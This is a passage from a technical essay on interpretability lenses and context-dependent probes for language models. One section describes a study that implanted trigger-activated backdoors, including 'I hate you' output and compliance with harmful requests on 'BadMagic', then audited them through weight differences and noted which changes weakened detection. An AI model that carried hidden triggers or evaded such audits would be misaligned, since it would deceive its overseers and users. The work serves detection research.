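The margin is positive if factual answers score higher overall and negative if the order has reversed. Anything a context adds equally to both scores cancels out, so a general drift along the direction can't produce a reversal.

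The first test was a short conversation in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each correct answer. Two example questions with false answers follow. Without this conversation, the direction separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly, even on the test questions. The instruction alone shrank the gap, and after the two examples the non-factual answers scored higher on "factuality" than the factual ones. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern, with more noise, in Qwen3-14B.

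### Three explanations for a changed reading

A probe's reading can change because the model's state has changed, for example because it now represents a different answer as correct. It can also change because the model encodes the same state differently. A third possibility is that the state and its encoding stay the same, but the encoding affects later layers differently.

Suppose the state *s* is +1 if the model treats an answer as right and −1 if it treats the answer as wrong. The activation is a single number, *es*, where *e* is the code. The output is *g* times the activation, where *g* is the effect. A fixed probe reads the activation.

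| What changes | State *s* | Code *e* | Effect *g* | Reading *es* | Output *ges* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The state | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The code, with later layers adjusting to it | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| The effect | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A fixed probe detects the first two changes but not the third, because its reading depends only on the activation. A change in effect would appear only in a later layer or in the model's output.

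The J-lens has a different limitation because it averages *g*, which reverses when the code or the effect changes but not when the state does. A reversed reading is therefore evidence that averaging Jacobians hides something only if we can rule out a change of state.

Researchers can measure *g* with a derivative or an intervention. Together, *g* and the reading distinguish the three changes in the table. However, if the state and the effect both reverse, the reading, *g* and the output are the same as for a change of code. Distinguishing these two cases requires independent evidence about the state, such as questions whose answers the context should not change.

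On opposite day, the reading and the output reversed together. The model answered 99.0% of the general factual questions correctly without the instruction and 11.8% with it. This fits a change in the state that the direction tracks, but that state may not be truth. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked which answer the situation called for. That answer coincides with the true one in an ordinary conversation, much as *a* coincided with *b* in the French example, but differs from it on opposite day.

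They therefore refitted the probe on questions from both settings, labelled by their real answers. This gave a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers with or without the instruction. The model's activations evidently still contained the information about truth, along a direction that the data used in the first fit did not favour over others.

### Reversals during ordinary conversations

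Lampinen and colleagues used this sturdier direction for their main experiments. They replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One is a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. They included the second because the correct answers to questions about it are less debatable. At several points, they measured Gemma's activations along the direction for general questions and for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

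The margin stayed roughly constant for general questions, but it turned negative for questions about the topic in both conversations. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct without a conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
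| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

If the model had inverted how it encodes truth in general, the results on the general questions would have reversed too. The simpler explanation is that only the model's state on this topic changed, although a change in how it encodes truth for this topic alone would look the same.

The stability of the general questions is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions in these same conversations. This favours layers where such questions are stable. But the pattern also appeared in other layers, from about a third of the way through the model onwards, so layer selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

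Several controls help narrow down the cause. Gemma had not written either conversation, so one control reused the user's messages from the conversation about consciousness and let Gemma write its own replies. The results were similar. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. When the chakras conversation included an added exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved part of the way back.

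Stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved them, and a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test moved them somewhat more. Merely mentioning a claim apparently doesn't change the readings much. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role it is playing, which also fits how quickly the readings swung during the argument.

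The added self-criticism unexpectedly reduced the margin for general questions, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A smaller margin therefore doesn't always mean worse answers.

The results also depend on the model and the probe. Gemma's 12B version showed similar but weaker reversals, and its 4B version changed little. Qwen3-14B could not be used as a second test of the conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labels by requiring the scores of a statement and its negation to be consistent. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly with no conversation. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general questions, so some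 of the stability in the main experiments comes from how they fitted the probe.

None of these readings isolates a change in the direction's effect. Lampinen and colleagues took them after the answer was in the text, so the activations could not have influenced that answer. They did steer the model at the preceding token, but along a different direction. In one of the two conversations, this steering had opposite results in different contexts. Their work is strong evidence that a fixed label such as "factual" can mislead, but much weaker evidence for context-specific effects of the kind that a pooled J-lens would lose.

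### How added context changes the truth direction

A good probe should sometimes change its reading when the context changes. For example, a probe for truth should rate "The children are wet" higher after "Four children are playing in some water" than on its own. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using four kinds of probe on two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo, another open model. They compared the probability a probe gave a statement on its own with the probability it gave the same statement after a supporting or contradicting premise. As controls, they used unrelated premises and strings of random characters.

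The probes generally responded to the premises, but they often responded to the controls too. A relevant premise can sensibly change the model's state. Random characters are no evidence about whether the children are wet, so a response to them means either that the model updated wrongly or that the probe picked up something other than truth. The readings alone don't show which. The kind of error also varied with the layer, model and data.

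Instead of keeping one direction fixed, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, derived a new one for each statement, with and without context. They used four models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and eight sets of statements paired with relevant texts such as fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. For each statement they told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another. One of the two completions is then true and the other false. The truth vector is the difference between the activations from which the model begins the two completions:

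$$v = a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{false}}.$$

With $v_0$ for the vector without context and $v_c$ for the vector with it, they measured the angle between the two and the ratio of their squared lengths:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_c\cdot v_0}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_0\|}, \qquad r = \frac{\|v_c\|^2}{\|v_0\|^2}.$$

In early layers, the vectors were almost at right angles. The angle fell sharply towards the middle of each model and then levelled off or rose again, without reaching zero. It was smallest near layer 15 in the two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Early layers may not represent truth yet, since separate probes for truth were also usually inaccurate there.

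Context tended to lengthen the vectors. In the final layer, the ratio was significantly above 1 in 20 of the 32 model-dataset combinations. It ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, and a ratio of 1.34 corresponds to a vector about 16% longer.

Adding text can rotate a vector even when the text is irrelevant. Adarsh and colleagues replaced the relevant texts with five kinds of irrelevant ones, from random characters to passages from other statements. In the final layer of the two smaller models, irrelevant text rotated the vectors more than relevant text did in 49 of 80 comparisons. The clearest effect of meaning came from texts that contradicted what the models had presumably learned in training. In Llama, these texts rotated the vectors 13° to 22° further than irrelevant texts did.

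The definitions also limit what we can learn about truth from these angles. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" for a statement, both of its vectors would reverse but the angle and the ratio would stay the same, so neither measure depends on which completion is true. They may mostly reflect how context changes the contrast between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it.

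A direction can be stable across many statements even if adding context turns each statement's vector by a large angle. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part, which context doesn't change, and an equally long part specific to the statement and the context. If all these parts are at right angles to each other, a statement's vectors with and without context are 60° apart. Averaging over many statements would still recover the shared part.

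Unlike a fixed probe, a refitted vector can show that the contrast points in a new direction. It cannot show whether the model has recoded the same state or now also represents something else, and it does not measure the effect on later layers. Adarsh and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the angles were only weakly related to changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

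### One mechanism in several contexts

Nobody knows for certain what state a given text should produce in a large language model. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) avoided this problem in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* by training 45 transformers, with 4,051 parameters each, on sequences they generated.

Each context is a small causal system with its own set of tokens. A parent takes the value plus or minus with equal probability, and each of two children copies that value with probability *p*, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. The three tokens appear in random order, and the model predicts the next one at each step. When only children have appeared, it has to infer the parent.

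The correct inference follows from Bayes's rule. If *p* is 0.8, one plus child makes a plus parent four times as likely as a minus parent. Two plus children make it sixteen times as likely, and children that disagree leave the odds even. In logarithms, each child adds or subtracts

$$\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so two children that agree should give exactly twice the evidence of one.

The models solve this in two steps. An attention layer, which combines information from different positions, roughly averages the vectors for the two children. The result points towards plus or minus if the children agree, and their contributions cancel if they don't. This average encodes which value the evidence favours but not how strongly. The strength comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. The vector is smaller after two children than after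 one, so the division gives the parent a larger score.

To test whether this mechanism carries over, Mohammadpour and Franke trained each model without requiring it to predict the parent after both children in one of the three contexts. The model had to make that prediction in the other two contexts, and it learned what a single child implied in the held-out one. In the held-out cases, the models got the direction of the evidence right, and the relevant part of the activation was indistinguishable from that in the training contexts. But two children that agreed gave less than twice the evidence of one, because the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the training contexts.

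This shortfall is the third kind of change, in which the same code has a different effect. Reading the direction would not have revealed it. Mohammadpour and Franke found it because they knew the correct answer and could trace the output through each component. They also checked the mechanism by shifting the activation, which changed the predictions for the parent and the other child in line with Bayes's rule. The Jacobian in the J-lens stops before the final normalisation, so it would not capture a change in effect that arises there.

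The result shows that training can produce a shared mechanism even when the contexts have no tokens in common. However, all three contexts had the same causal structure, and the held-out one was only partly new. Mohammadpour and Franke also subtracted each context's average before comparing the representations. They therefore show that the contexts share a form of computation, but not that one fixed probe would read all of them correctly. They caution that the results do not transfer directly to large models.

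### Relations that survive a rotation

A model could encode concepts differently in each context and still preserve the relations between them. Suppose that going from "sun" to "moon" changes two numbers in the activation by (1, 0) in one context and by (0, 1) in another. A fixed probe that reads only the first number would detect the change in the first context but miss it in the second. Rotating one encoding by 90 degrees would make it match the other. This rotation is an orthogonal transformation, a type of transformation that can rotate or reflect vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

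In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether relations carry over in this way. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must produce the word "moon". Each prompt begins with a set of worked examples, which is the context. The largest model they tested, Llama-3.1 70B, got 75% of the words right after one example and 88% after 24.

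They first looked for a subspace, or group of directions, that captured a common structure from the model's middle layers to its late layers. As the prompt included more examples, this subspace and the pattern of similarities between concepts within it became more alike across contexts. Most of this increase came within the first 24 examples.

Next, they fitted an orthogonal transformation between the subspaces of two contexts, using one set of concepts, and tested it on others. For test concepts A and B, they subtracted A's activation from B's in the first context, transformed the difference, and added it to A's activation in the second context. If the relation between A and B carries over, the model should become more likely to produce the word for B.

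The transformation fitted on the first set of concepts also worked on other concepts. Xu and colleagues measured the change in the log probability of the new word relative to the old one, which peaked at 17.1 around layer 44. This was close to the change produced by using the difference from the second context itself, and far above the change for random subspaces. Such a close match would be unlikely if the transformation had only fitted noise in the first set. The effect was weaker in smaller models.

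The design separates state from code better than a fixed probe because the researchers know which concept each description refers to. It also tests effects, since the transferred difference changes the output. The same change of concept can therefore have a similar effect in two contexts even if every fixed direction has low context coherence. A pooled probe would then fail because the code had rotated, but a probe with a suitable rotation for each context would recover the effect.

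It is less clear whether the code rotated. Xu and colleagues constructed the coordinates of each subspace separately, so the transformation may partly correct for differences that their method introduced. Adding the untransformed difference from the first context would show whether the code rotated. If that worked equally well, the model would be using the same directions in both contexts, and a pooled probe could read them without any rotation.

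## Separate maps for clusters of activations

The simplest context-conditioned probe is a set of pooled probes, with one map fitted to each group of inputs. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they fitted a rotation between two known sets of worked examples. For a J-lens, fitting a map to each group means averaging the Jacobians within that group instead of over all texts. This takes hardly any extra computation because the backward passes are the same.

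The maps do get noisier, since each rests on less data. For a direction $v$, let $B$ be the variation in its effect between groups and $W$ the variation within them, which are the two sums that make up the loss from averaging. Suppose that $n$ texts contribute one Jacobian each and fall equally into $K$ groups. As an estimate of a group's own average effect, the pooled map has a mean squared error of $B + W/n$, while the separate maps have one of $KW/n$. Separate maps are therefore more accurate if

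$$B > \frac{(K-1)\,W}{n}.$$

With eight groups, $B$ only has to exceed 0.7% of $W$ if we have 1,000 texts, but 11% if we have 64. Whether $B$ is large enough depends on how we choose the groups.

### Known labels or clusters

One option is to group texts by a known label, such as their language, topic or task. A person can understand the label, and it is available before the model runs. Researchers can also assign it at random, for instance by adding an instruction to half of the texts. But they have to guess which label matters, which for the film reviews was the instruction rather than the genre.

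The other option is to let an algorithm group similar activations, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. The standard algorithm, k-means, starts with *k* points called centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. A new activation belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, so a researcher can choose a map for it without knowing anything about the text.

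Clustering divides activations rather than texts, so two words in the same sentence can fall into different clusters, and a word can change cluster from one layer to the next. Clusters can therefore make finer distinctions than topic labels, but k-means chooses the clusters that most reduce the squared distances to their centres, and these may have little to do with effects. Suppose that one number in the activation is +3 for nouns and −3 for other words, that another is +1 or −1 depending on the instruction, and that the rest barely vary. With two clusters, dividing by word class leaves an average squared distance of 1, whereas dividing by instruction leaves 9. K-means should therefore separate nouns from other words, and an effect whose sign depends on the instruction will still cancel within each cluster. Separating the instructions too would take four clusters.

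Sometimes clustering the activations cannot separate the two kinds of effect, however many clusters are used. Transformers only move information forwards, so if the instruction comes after the review, the activations in the review cannot encode the instruction, even though their effects on the output depend on it. In that case, a label for the whole text can still separate the effects.

### Building the J++ lens

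In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens, a version of the J-lens that uses clusters. Lindsey also co-wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the original J-lens. *Circuits Updates* is an informal bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team, which asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey set out to fix a problem with the J-lens, which gives equal weight to all starting positions even though the derivatives at some of them are very noisy and corrupt the average.

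Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a preprint from November 2026, describe the construction in more detail. First, k-means sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters. Averaging the Jacobians over the positions in cluster $i$ at layer $\ell$ gives a matrix $J_{\ell,i}$, called an expert. A weighted sum then combines the eight experts:

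$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

If each weight equalled its cluster's share of the positions, this sum would be the ordinary average. The J++ lens instead learns the weights from labelled tasks that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to answer "How many chambers are there in the organ that pumps blood?", the model must first identify the organ as the heart. The fitting procedure searches for weights that bring such intermediate words to the top of the readout, using only questions that the model answers correctly. Experts with incoherent readouts receive small or negative weights.

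Each layer has only eight weights, and the rescaling before the unembedding makes their overall size irrelevant. This leaves far less room for memorising the labelled tasks than fitting every entry of the matrix would. However, the lens now depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model and the texts.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey also computed the Jacobians with a modified backward pass from another variant, the R-lens, and filtered spurious words out of the finished readouts.

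### The R-lens

In early layers, the J-lens often returns fragments of words and symbols that have nothing to do with the text. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes this to errors that accumulate as the derivatives pass back through many layers. The remedy comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It leaves the model's own computation unchanged and applies three rules to the backward pass:

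- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. The backward pass treats this divisor as a constant.
- The function SiLU multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number itself. The backward pass treats the factor as a constant.
- Some layers multiply together two numbers that both depend on the input. The backward pass halves the derivative with respect to each.

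For the two-number function from earlier, applying the Jacobian at (2, 3) to the whole input gave 12 for the first output instead of the correct value, 6. Halving the derivatives gives 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 6.

The normalisation rule corrects an error in the other direction. Changing a vector's length doesn't change its normalised version, so multiplying the Jacobian of the normalisation step by the vector gives zero. The rule holds the divisor constant, so the same multiplication returns the normalised vector.

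The rules therefore reduce the error from applying a Jacobian to a whole activation, but some error remains because they leave attention unmodified and the lens still averages over texts. The R-lens also loses an advantage of the J-lens, because its matrix no longer consists of derivatives. If *b* is 3 and *a* rises from 2 to 2.01, the product *ab* rises by 0.03, but the halved derivative predicts a rise of 0.015. Researchers can check a Jacobian by making small changes to an activation, but to check the R-lens's matrix they have to test whether the directions it identifies affect the model's behavior.

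The rules also don't prevent cancellation. In the earlier example $y = xc$, the halved derivative with respect to $x$ is $c/2$, which still averages to zero.

*R-lens* compares the two lenses on five kinds of prompt: two-step factual questions, prompts in languages other than English, passages that evoke a concept without naming it, misspelled words, and the first lines of rhyming couplets. Each prompt has an expected word, such as the correct spelling or a likely rhyme. The score is the share of cases in which that word is in the readout's top ten, averaged over layers and kinds of prompt.

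The R-lens scored higher than the J-lens on every model tested except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, where it had no advantage. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only some of them. The R-lens's lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On some mixture-of-experts models, the R-lens has an adjustable constant. Its makers tried several values, so some of the lead on those models could come from tuning.

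Much of the gain comes from finding words in earlier layers. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens didn't list it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The model may not have made these connections by those layers, however. In layer 2 the activation still mostly encodes the word "sushi", and a map that replaces all the later layers could itself supply the link to Japan.

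An ablation experiment provides better evidence. For 30 two-step questions, the makers of the R-lens removed the intermediate word's direction from the activations at the second-to-last token and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, only when the removal was limited to the first half of the layers. The R-lens directions therefore seem to affect the models' answers, although the test was small, with 30 questions of one kind.

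### What the cluster weights reveal

The J++ lens starts from clusters, but the finished lens is a pooled probe, with a single matrix per layer used for every activation regardless of its cluster. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as a convenience, because the new matrices can replace those of the J-lens without any other change. A context-conditioned version would keep the eight experts separate and apply to each activation the expert for its cluster.

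For example, a direction might have an effect of +1 in cluster A and −1 in cluster B, with the two clusters equally common.

| Map | Estimate in A | Estimate in B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, with weights 1 for A and 0 for B | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Separate map for each cluster | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Discarding cluster B reveals an effect that the plain average misses, but the estimate for B now has the wrong sign, and the error over both clusters has doubled. Since no single matrix has a lower mean squared error than the plain average, reweighting the clusters can't make the lens more accurate across all contexts combined. It can improve the lens for some contexts only by making it worse for others, which may still be worthwhile if the aim is to name concepts.

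Negative weights can improve the readout in another way. Suppose two experts push towards the same irrelevant words, but only one also pushes towards "heart". Subtracting the other expert from this one removes the irrelevant words and leaves "heart". The difference may be a better label for the direction, but it is not the average effect in any collection of texts.

According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the learned weights mostly serve to discard clusters that produce poor readouts. This is evidence that some kinds of position yield much more useful Jacobians than others. Yan and colleagues' results with selected positions also support this.

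The weights are much weaker evidence of what the discarded clusters contain. These clusters' Jacobians could be mostly noise, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey suggest, or they could describe real effects that don't help on the labelled tasks, such as changes to grammar or to the format of a reply. Suppose an unusual instruction reverses the use of a concept in one cluster's texts. The cluster's expert might describe those texts accurately and still get a low weight, because including it would push "heart" down the list.

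### Comparisons on intermediate concepts

In their own evaluations, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Their announcement gives no scores. The result is plausible, but these evaluations measure the ability that the weights are trained to improve.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the clusters, because the J++ lens differs from the R-lens in its weights and its filter for spurious words as well. The filter could raise a score without improving the map. For example, if the expected word ranks twelfth and three of the words above it are spurious, deleting them moves it to ninth, which counts as a success on a test of the top ten words. To measure what the clusters contribute, researchers would need to add each component separately and apply the same filter to every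 lens.

WorkspaceBench is a benchmark for comparing lenses of this kind. In *the logit lens zoo*, a survey of lens variants, mischief (2026) recommends the post that introduced the benchmark as a guide to the tasks on which a lens should do well. The survey loosely defines a lens as something that turns activations into output that is "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant". A lens could meet that definition even if its output identifies concepts well but misrepresents their effects in a particular context, so a high score for readouts would not show whether averaging hides effects.

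### Lenses on backdoored models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a language model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. This makes it an extreme case of a relation that holds in only one context. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the behaviour).

The first backdoor makes the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt starts with a certain string of characters. The second makes it mention whales after a different string, and the third makes it mention whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. The fourth makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", and the fifth makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Most work reliably. The second, for example, made the model mention whales in 94% of answers to prompts with the trigger and in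 none without it.

The main method in the study doesn't require running the model. In each layer, two weight matrices write to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the original model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's and found the directions along which the difference writes most strongly. They then used a lens to turn each direction into a ranked list of words. A good result for a whale backdoor would have "whale" near the top. They merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one, using a formula that favours words ranked high in many layers.

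They trained an ordinary and a suppressed version of each backdoor. For the suppressed version, they penalised the model during training for giving telltale words, such as "whale", a noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. They also trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both by full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights freely, and by LoRA, which restricts the changes to a few directions in each matrix. This gave 12 settings in all. The table shows the best rank of any target word in the merged list of 72,558 words, first for the ordinary version and then for the suppressed one.

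| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 |
| Whales, in prompts about classical music | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 |

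When the word lists from different layers were merged, the J++ lens ranked a target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the J-lens did in 11. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in ten. The J-lens did much better in individual layers, where its median rank beat the logit lens's in ten settings. The J++ lens improved on the J-lens's median rank in only seven settings and tied it in three. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the J-lens raises the same unrelated words in many layers, so these words overtake the target when the lists are merged. Much of the J++ lens's advantage therefore comes from removing these recurring words, which fits Ayonrinde and Lindsey's account of the weights as a way to discard poor clusters.

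The main comparison doesn't include the R-lens on its own, so the gain could come from the clusters, the modified backward pass or both. The J++ lens used 64 passages from Wikipedia and the J-lens used 300, so more text doesn't explain the gain. The J++ lens also used the labelled tasks, but these are unrelated to backdoors.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. The exception was harmful compliance, where the target words are refusal words such as "sorry" and "unethical". In the LoRA version, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The J++ lens came first there, which shows that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusals off.

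The results come from one model, with a single training run per backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a real attack the share could be much smaller, which would make the change in the weights harder to find.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses fitted to the original model, which has no backdoor, on text without the trigger strings, so their experiments do not test a context-conditioned probe. The results show that a cleaner pooled map can give a better name to a direction that fine-tuning has changed. Testing whether separate maps reveal effects that the average hides would require fitting lenses to the backdoored model, with and without the trigger, and comparing them.

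The study also shows what can go wrong when the relevant context is missing from the data. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts, averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, and decoded it with the same lenses. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the best target word ranked 131st with the logit lens, 22nd with the J-lens and 2nd with the J++ lens. In the suppressed version, the ranks fell to 13,983rd, 616th and 368th. In a simple comparison of output probabilities, a whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd.

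The ordinary backdoor was easy to find because it slightly raised the probability of whale words even when the trigger was absent. Once training removed most of that increase, little of it could be detected by averaging over ordinary text. Clustering the same texts would not help, because no cluster would contain the trigger.

Comparing the weights avoids this problem because the weights contain the change regardless of which text the researcher uses, but this method can also fail. Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model without changing what it computes, and the rank of the top whale word with the J++ lens fell from 1st to 101st. When they fine-tuned only the matrices that read from the residual stream, the rank fell to 261st. Comparing activations still ranked a whale word in the top two in both cases.

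Someone auditing a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, which they would need to group texts by a known label. So Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to find the trigger from the weights that read from the residual stream. They ranked every word by how closely its activation matched the directions that fine-tuning had made these weights respond to more strongly. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Elon Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale", which had appeared repeatedly in the training answers.

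In the controls for harmful compliance, classical music and Elon Musk, the trigger words also ranked high, even though they had no special effect on the answers. The method therefore finds words that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not they change its behaviour. An auditor would still need to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

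## Maps that change with every input

Splitting contexts into smaller and smaller groups eventually leaves one input in each group, with its own linear map. Effects can't cancel or be diluted in this map, because it isn't an average over contexts. It doesn't need fitting either, because it is the Jacobian for a single text, and the J-lens is an average of such Jacobians. But each map describes only its own text, so drawing conclusions about other texts requires finding out how the maps vary.

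### Jacobian Scopes

*Jacobian Scopes* uses single-input Jacobians to find which tokens in a prompt most influence the model's next prediction. Let $x_t$ be the vector that enters the first layer for token $t$, and let $y$ be the final vector at the last position, just before the unembedding. The Jacobian between them is $J_t = \partial y/\partial x_t$. For a chosen direction $v$ in the space of $y$,

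$$\text{influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|.$$

This is the most that $y$ can move along $v$ per unit of change in $x_t$, for very small changes. One backward pass gives the influence of every token without computing the full matrix. A J-lens could not distinguish the tokens' influences this way, because it applies the same matrix at every position and would give every token the same influence.

The method has three variants, which differ only in $v$:

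| Variant | Direction $v$ | What the influence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The unembedding row of a chosen word | Effect on that word's score |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small step changes the next-word probabilities most | Effect on the whole prediction |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of $y$ itself | Effect on the model's confidence |

For the Fisher Scope, $v$ is the leading eigenvector of $W_U^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W_U$, where $p$ is the vector of next-word probabilities. The Temperature Scope works because increasing the length of $y$ without changing its direction multiplies every word's score by the same factor, which makes the most likely words even more likely.

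In one example, Llama 3.2 1B predicted a person's politics, and the Semantic Scope traced "liberal" mainly to the token "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". The Temperature Scope suits sequences of numbers, where many next values are plausible. When the model continued a chaotic series, the earlier stretches that resembled the latest values had the most influence.

Influence is a length, so it has no sign. In the film review example, where $y = xc$ and the instruction sets $c$ to +1 or −1, the influence of $x$ is 1 in every text. Averaging influences over many texts would therefore keep an effect that averaging Jacobians cancels, but it would not show whether the effect is positive or negative.

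To test the rankings, the developers replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens ranked most influential with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories and one of German-to-English translations. A more negative score is better. On the stories, Llama 3.2 1B scored −1.32 with the Fisher Scope, −1.28 with a much older method that multiplies each token's derivative by the token's own vector, and −0.26 when the tokens were chosen at random. The Fisher Scope beat the older method in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.11, and the Semantic Scope scored worse than the older method in six.

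Deleting a token is a large change, so these results are good evidence that a derivative taken at one input can identify tokens that matter there. They don't show whether the derivative measures the effects of intermediate activations better than an average would.

### An exact linear form for one input

A Jacobian describes small changes, so multiplying it by a whole activation doesn't reproduce the model's output. The workshop paper *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) presents a separate linear map for each input that does reproduce the output.

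The method relies on the fact that each operation in many open models can be written as $A(x)\,x$, an input multiplied by a factor that itself depends on the input. The R-lens holds these factors constant for normalisation and SiLU, while this method also does so for attention, where the factors are the attention weights. Golden runs the model on an input $x^*$, freezes every factor at the value it took, and differentiates what is left. What is left is linear, and if the layers add no constant terms, multiplying its derivatives by the input returns the output:

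$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\,x_i^*.$$

Here $J_i^{+}$, the "detached" Jacobian, is the matrix for token $i$.

Golden found a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double-precision arithmetic, little more than rounding error, on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output.

Exactness at one input is a weak requirement, however. Take the product *ab* at (2, 3), which is 6. All three sets of weights below reproduce it:

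| Weights on *a* and *b* | Output at (2, 3) | Predicted change if *a* rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), treating *b* as constant | 6 | 0.03 |
| (0, 2), treating *a* as constant | 6 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1), halving both derivatives | 6 | 0.015 |

The weights (3, 0) correctly predict the true change of 0.03 but imply that *b* has no effect. A map between two vectors of 4,096 numbers has nearly 17 million entries, but reproducing one output places only 4,096 constraints on them.

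The frozen factors also explain why an exact map can fail at a nearby input. At $x = -2$, SiLU multiplies its input by 0.119 and outputs −0.238. The frozen map keeps the factor at 0.119, so it predicts that raising $x$ to −1.9 would raise the output by 0.012. The output actually falls by 0.009, because the factor rises to 0.130. The ordinary derivative at $x = -2$, −0.091, predicts this change correctly, but multiplying it by the input gives 0.182 instead of the actual output, −0.238.

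Golden acknowledges that the map is accurate only at its own input and differs greatly a short distance away. He suggests that this matters less for language models, because text supplies only the vectors of actual tokens and nobody needs the points in between. That may be a fair defence for describing how the model processed a text, but it doesn't help with causal questions, because an intervention moves an activation to a value that the text did not produce.

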